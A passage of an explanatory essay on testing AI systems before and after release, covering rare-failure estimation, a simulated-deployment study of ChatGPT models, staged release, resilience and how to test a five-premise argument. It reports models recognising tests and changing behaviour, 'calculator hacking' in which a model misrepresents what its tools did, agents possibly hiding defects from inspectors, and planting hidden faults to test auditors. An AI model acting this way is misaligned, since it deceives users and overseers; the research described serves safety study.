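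If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimated risk is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate risks of about this size from 500 samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, and proposes a way to score estimates that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

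These methods still depend on the test queries resembling the real ones. Jones and colleagues assumed that both came from the same source, but noted that people may find new uses for a model or adapt their attacks to it. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. They could predict the worst risk among queries they had set aside, but they had drawn those queries at random from the same collection. Researchers also have to specify a harmful behaviour before they can estimate its probability, so these methods are better at finding rare failures than ones nobody has thought of.

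### Rehearsing a release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by OpenAI researchers to make testing depend less on what testers can imagine. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and used the rates of 20 known kinds as forecasts. After the release, they measured the same things in real conversations.

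When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. They were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The worst forecast for the model GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many of them hardly changed.

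Another advantage of rehearsals is that models find them hard to tell from real use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It labelled rehearsed conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

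Agents are harder to test in advance, because it is risky to let an untested agent act on real files and accounts. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the agents' tools, then asked a judge to pick the real run from a pair. When the simulating model could consult the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce. Without those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

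A rehearsal with a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Old conversations also cannot show what a model will do with a kind of tool that its predecessors never had. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such sudden changes, which matter most to the five-premise argument.

### Letting surprises come small

If testing cannot find every surprise, developers can release AI gradually and try to catch each one while it is still small. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company whose plan was to build superhuman AI without selling weaker systems first. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now places more importance on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He thinks that even most people who work on AI cannot imagine how powerful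 it will become, and that companies and governments will change their behaviour once they see that power.

Patel argued that aeroplanes crash less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux are harder to find, mostly because people used these systems, noticed failures and corrected them. He saw no reason why superhuman AI should be different. But an AI failure might differ from a plane crash, which leaves the rest of the industry intact to learn from it. Steven Byrnes also fears that a sufficiently capable agent would hide its defects from inspectors.

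Developers can also widen access to a finished model in stages. By the rule of three, a model that has been used n times without a failure could still have a failure rate of up to 3/n, so the next 10n uses could produce up to 30 failures on average. Going straight from 10,000 tests to 100 million uses could produce 30,000. Smaller steps therefore limit the number of unexpected failures, provided that the new uses resemble the old ones and somebody notices the failures. This works well for harms that people could recover from even if they happened 30 times.

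The stages of a release must also expand what the model can do and interact with if they are to show how it behaves in richer surroundings. A million more people chatting with a model will not reveal what it does once it can spend money. A developer would have to add tools, permissions and contact with other agents one step at a time, and watch each step long enough to see delayed effects. Meta's Muse reached millions of people within weeks, which leaves little time to study agents whose tasks may last for months.

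Gradual release fails if the dangerous change comes only after wide adoption. Every earlier stage would go well, which would encourage people to rely on the system. The interview describes one way this might happen. Sutskever imagined a first superintelligence that resembles an eager 15-year-old, knowing little but able to learn any job. Patel suggested that if copies learned different jobs across the economy and then pooled what they had learned, they would produce one model that could do every job, even if nobody had improved its design. He asked whether broad deployment could set off an intelligence explosion.

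Sutskever answered that very rapid economic growth was possible, but its speed was hard to predict because the world is large and parts of it move slowly. He would like the power of the strongest systems to be limited, but he is not sure how to do it. His answer does not remove the problem, because the model could change quickly even if most of the economy changes slowly.

The objection is strongest for systems that keep learning while in use and for groups of interacting agents, where the number of copies could itself change how they behave. It is weaker for a model with fixed weights whose users work separately. More users then mostly mean more chances to see the same rare behaviours, and a gradual release should reveal the more common ones first.

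### Preparing for surprises that nobody finds

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more emphasis on institutions and on coping with failures. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they see alignment as only one of many defences. They call resilience the most neglected of these and want to make it central. RAND (2026), a policy research organisation, defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, and also wants it to be the main goal of AI policy.

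Resilience mainly makes harm easier to reverse, and it does not require predicting the behaviour that causes the harm. A hospital that can work without AI for a week has some protection against a misaligned agent, an ordinary software bug and a supplier's bankruptcy. It has less protection against an opponent that notices the back-up plan and attacks that too. Staff can also forget how to work without AI, so the rapid adoption that Pendleton and colleagues describe could weaken resilience when it is most needed.

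Kapoor and colleagues also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. If they are right, people will have more time to notice problems and respond. Like Silver and Sutton, they cite slow clinical trials as an example. They want to reform such procedures as well as rely on them, since slowness can delay benefits as well as harm. These delays matter less for agents that work online.

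Societies may not pay for preparation even when they know it is worthwhile. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) calls warnings of human extinction from AI sincere but wrong, yet agrees that societies spend too little on preparing for catastrophes. It cites a 2019 report that put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations made by at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since the 2009 flu pandemic.

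"AI resilience" is also a vague goal. More than 50 experts gave their views for ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* and did not entirely agree on a definition. People who manage back-ups take it to mean restoring what an agent has deleted, while people who deal with regulators take it to mean proof of proper control. A government that adopted resilience as its main goal would still have to decide which failures to prepare for and how quickly services should recover.

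### Could anything refute the argument?

Stated loosely, the five-premise argument is very hard to refute. If an AI system does something strange, the argument's supporters can count that as confirmation. If nothing strange happens, they can reply that the system's experience is not yet wide enough. The main problem is premise 4, which does not specify a system, a date or a standard for what counts as predictable. A forecast that fits every outcome cannot help anyone decide how much to spend on precautions or when to relax them.

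Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003% or more. Their audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found none. The prediction could have failed, since calculator hacking had appeared with GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.4 was working in much the same surroundings as its predecessors, and the ChatGPT study left out coding agents, business customers and conversations with attached files. The result is evidence that a new model can be free of common surprises, but the study did not test how wider experience would affect a model's behaviour.

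A fair test of premise 4 would compare wider experience with more of the same. A developer could train two copies of a model further, using the same amount of computing power for each, one on familiar kinds of data and the other on something new, such as tasks that last for months. Before this training, forecasters who had studied only the original model would predict how often each copy would show each behaviour on a list, and set a maximum rate for any harmful behaviour not on the list. Auditors who did not know which copy was which would then measure both. If premise 4 is right, the forecasts should be clearly worse for the copy with new experience. If they were about equally accurate for both copies, in several trials with different kinds of experience, that would be strong evidence against the premise, at least for changes of that size. A similar trial could test richer surroundings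 by giving one copy new tools and leaving both copies' weights unchanged.

Sceptics should also state what would change their minds. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test repeatedly whether agents can do open-ended AI research, to get early warning of AI that speeds up its own development. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. If Kapoor and colleagues announced in advance which result would make them expect much faster change, these experiments would also test their own view.

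To test premise 5, researchers can measure some of the conditions for a catastrophe rather than wait for one. For example, a developer could train hidden faults into copies of a model, like the poisonous recipes that appeared only for fish dishes, and give them to testers who do not know what to look for. The share of faults the testers found would indicate how often tests miss harmful behaviour. The developer could then run the faulty copies in a simulated company and time how long the staff took to notice and repair the damage.
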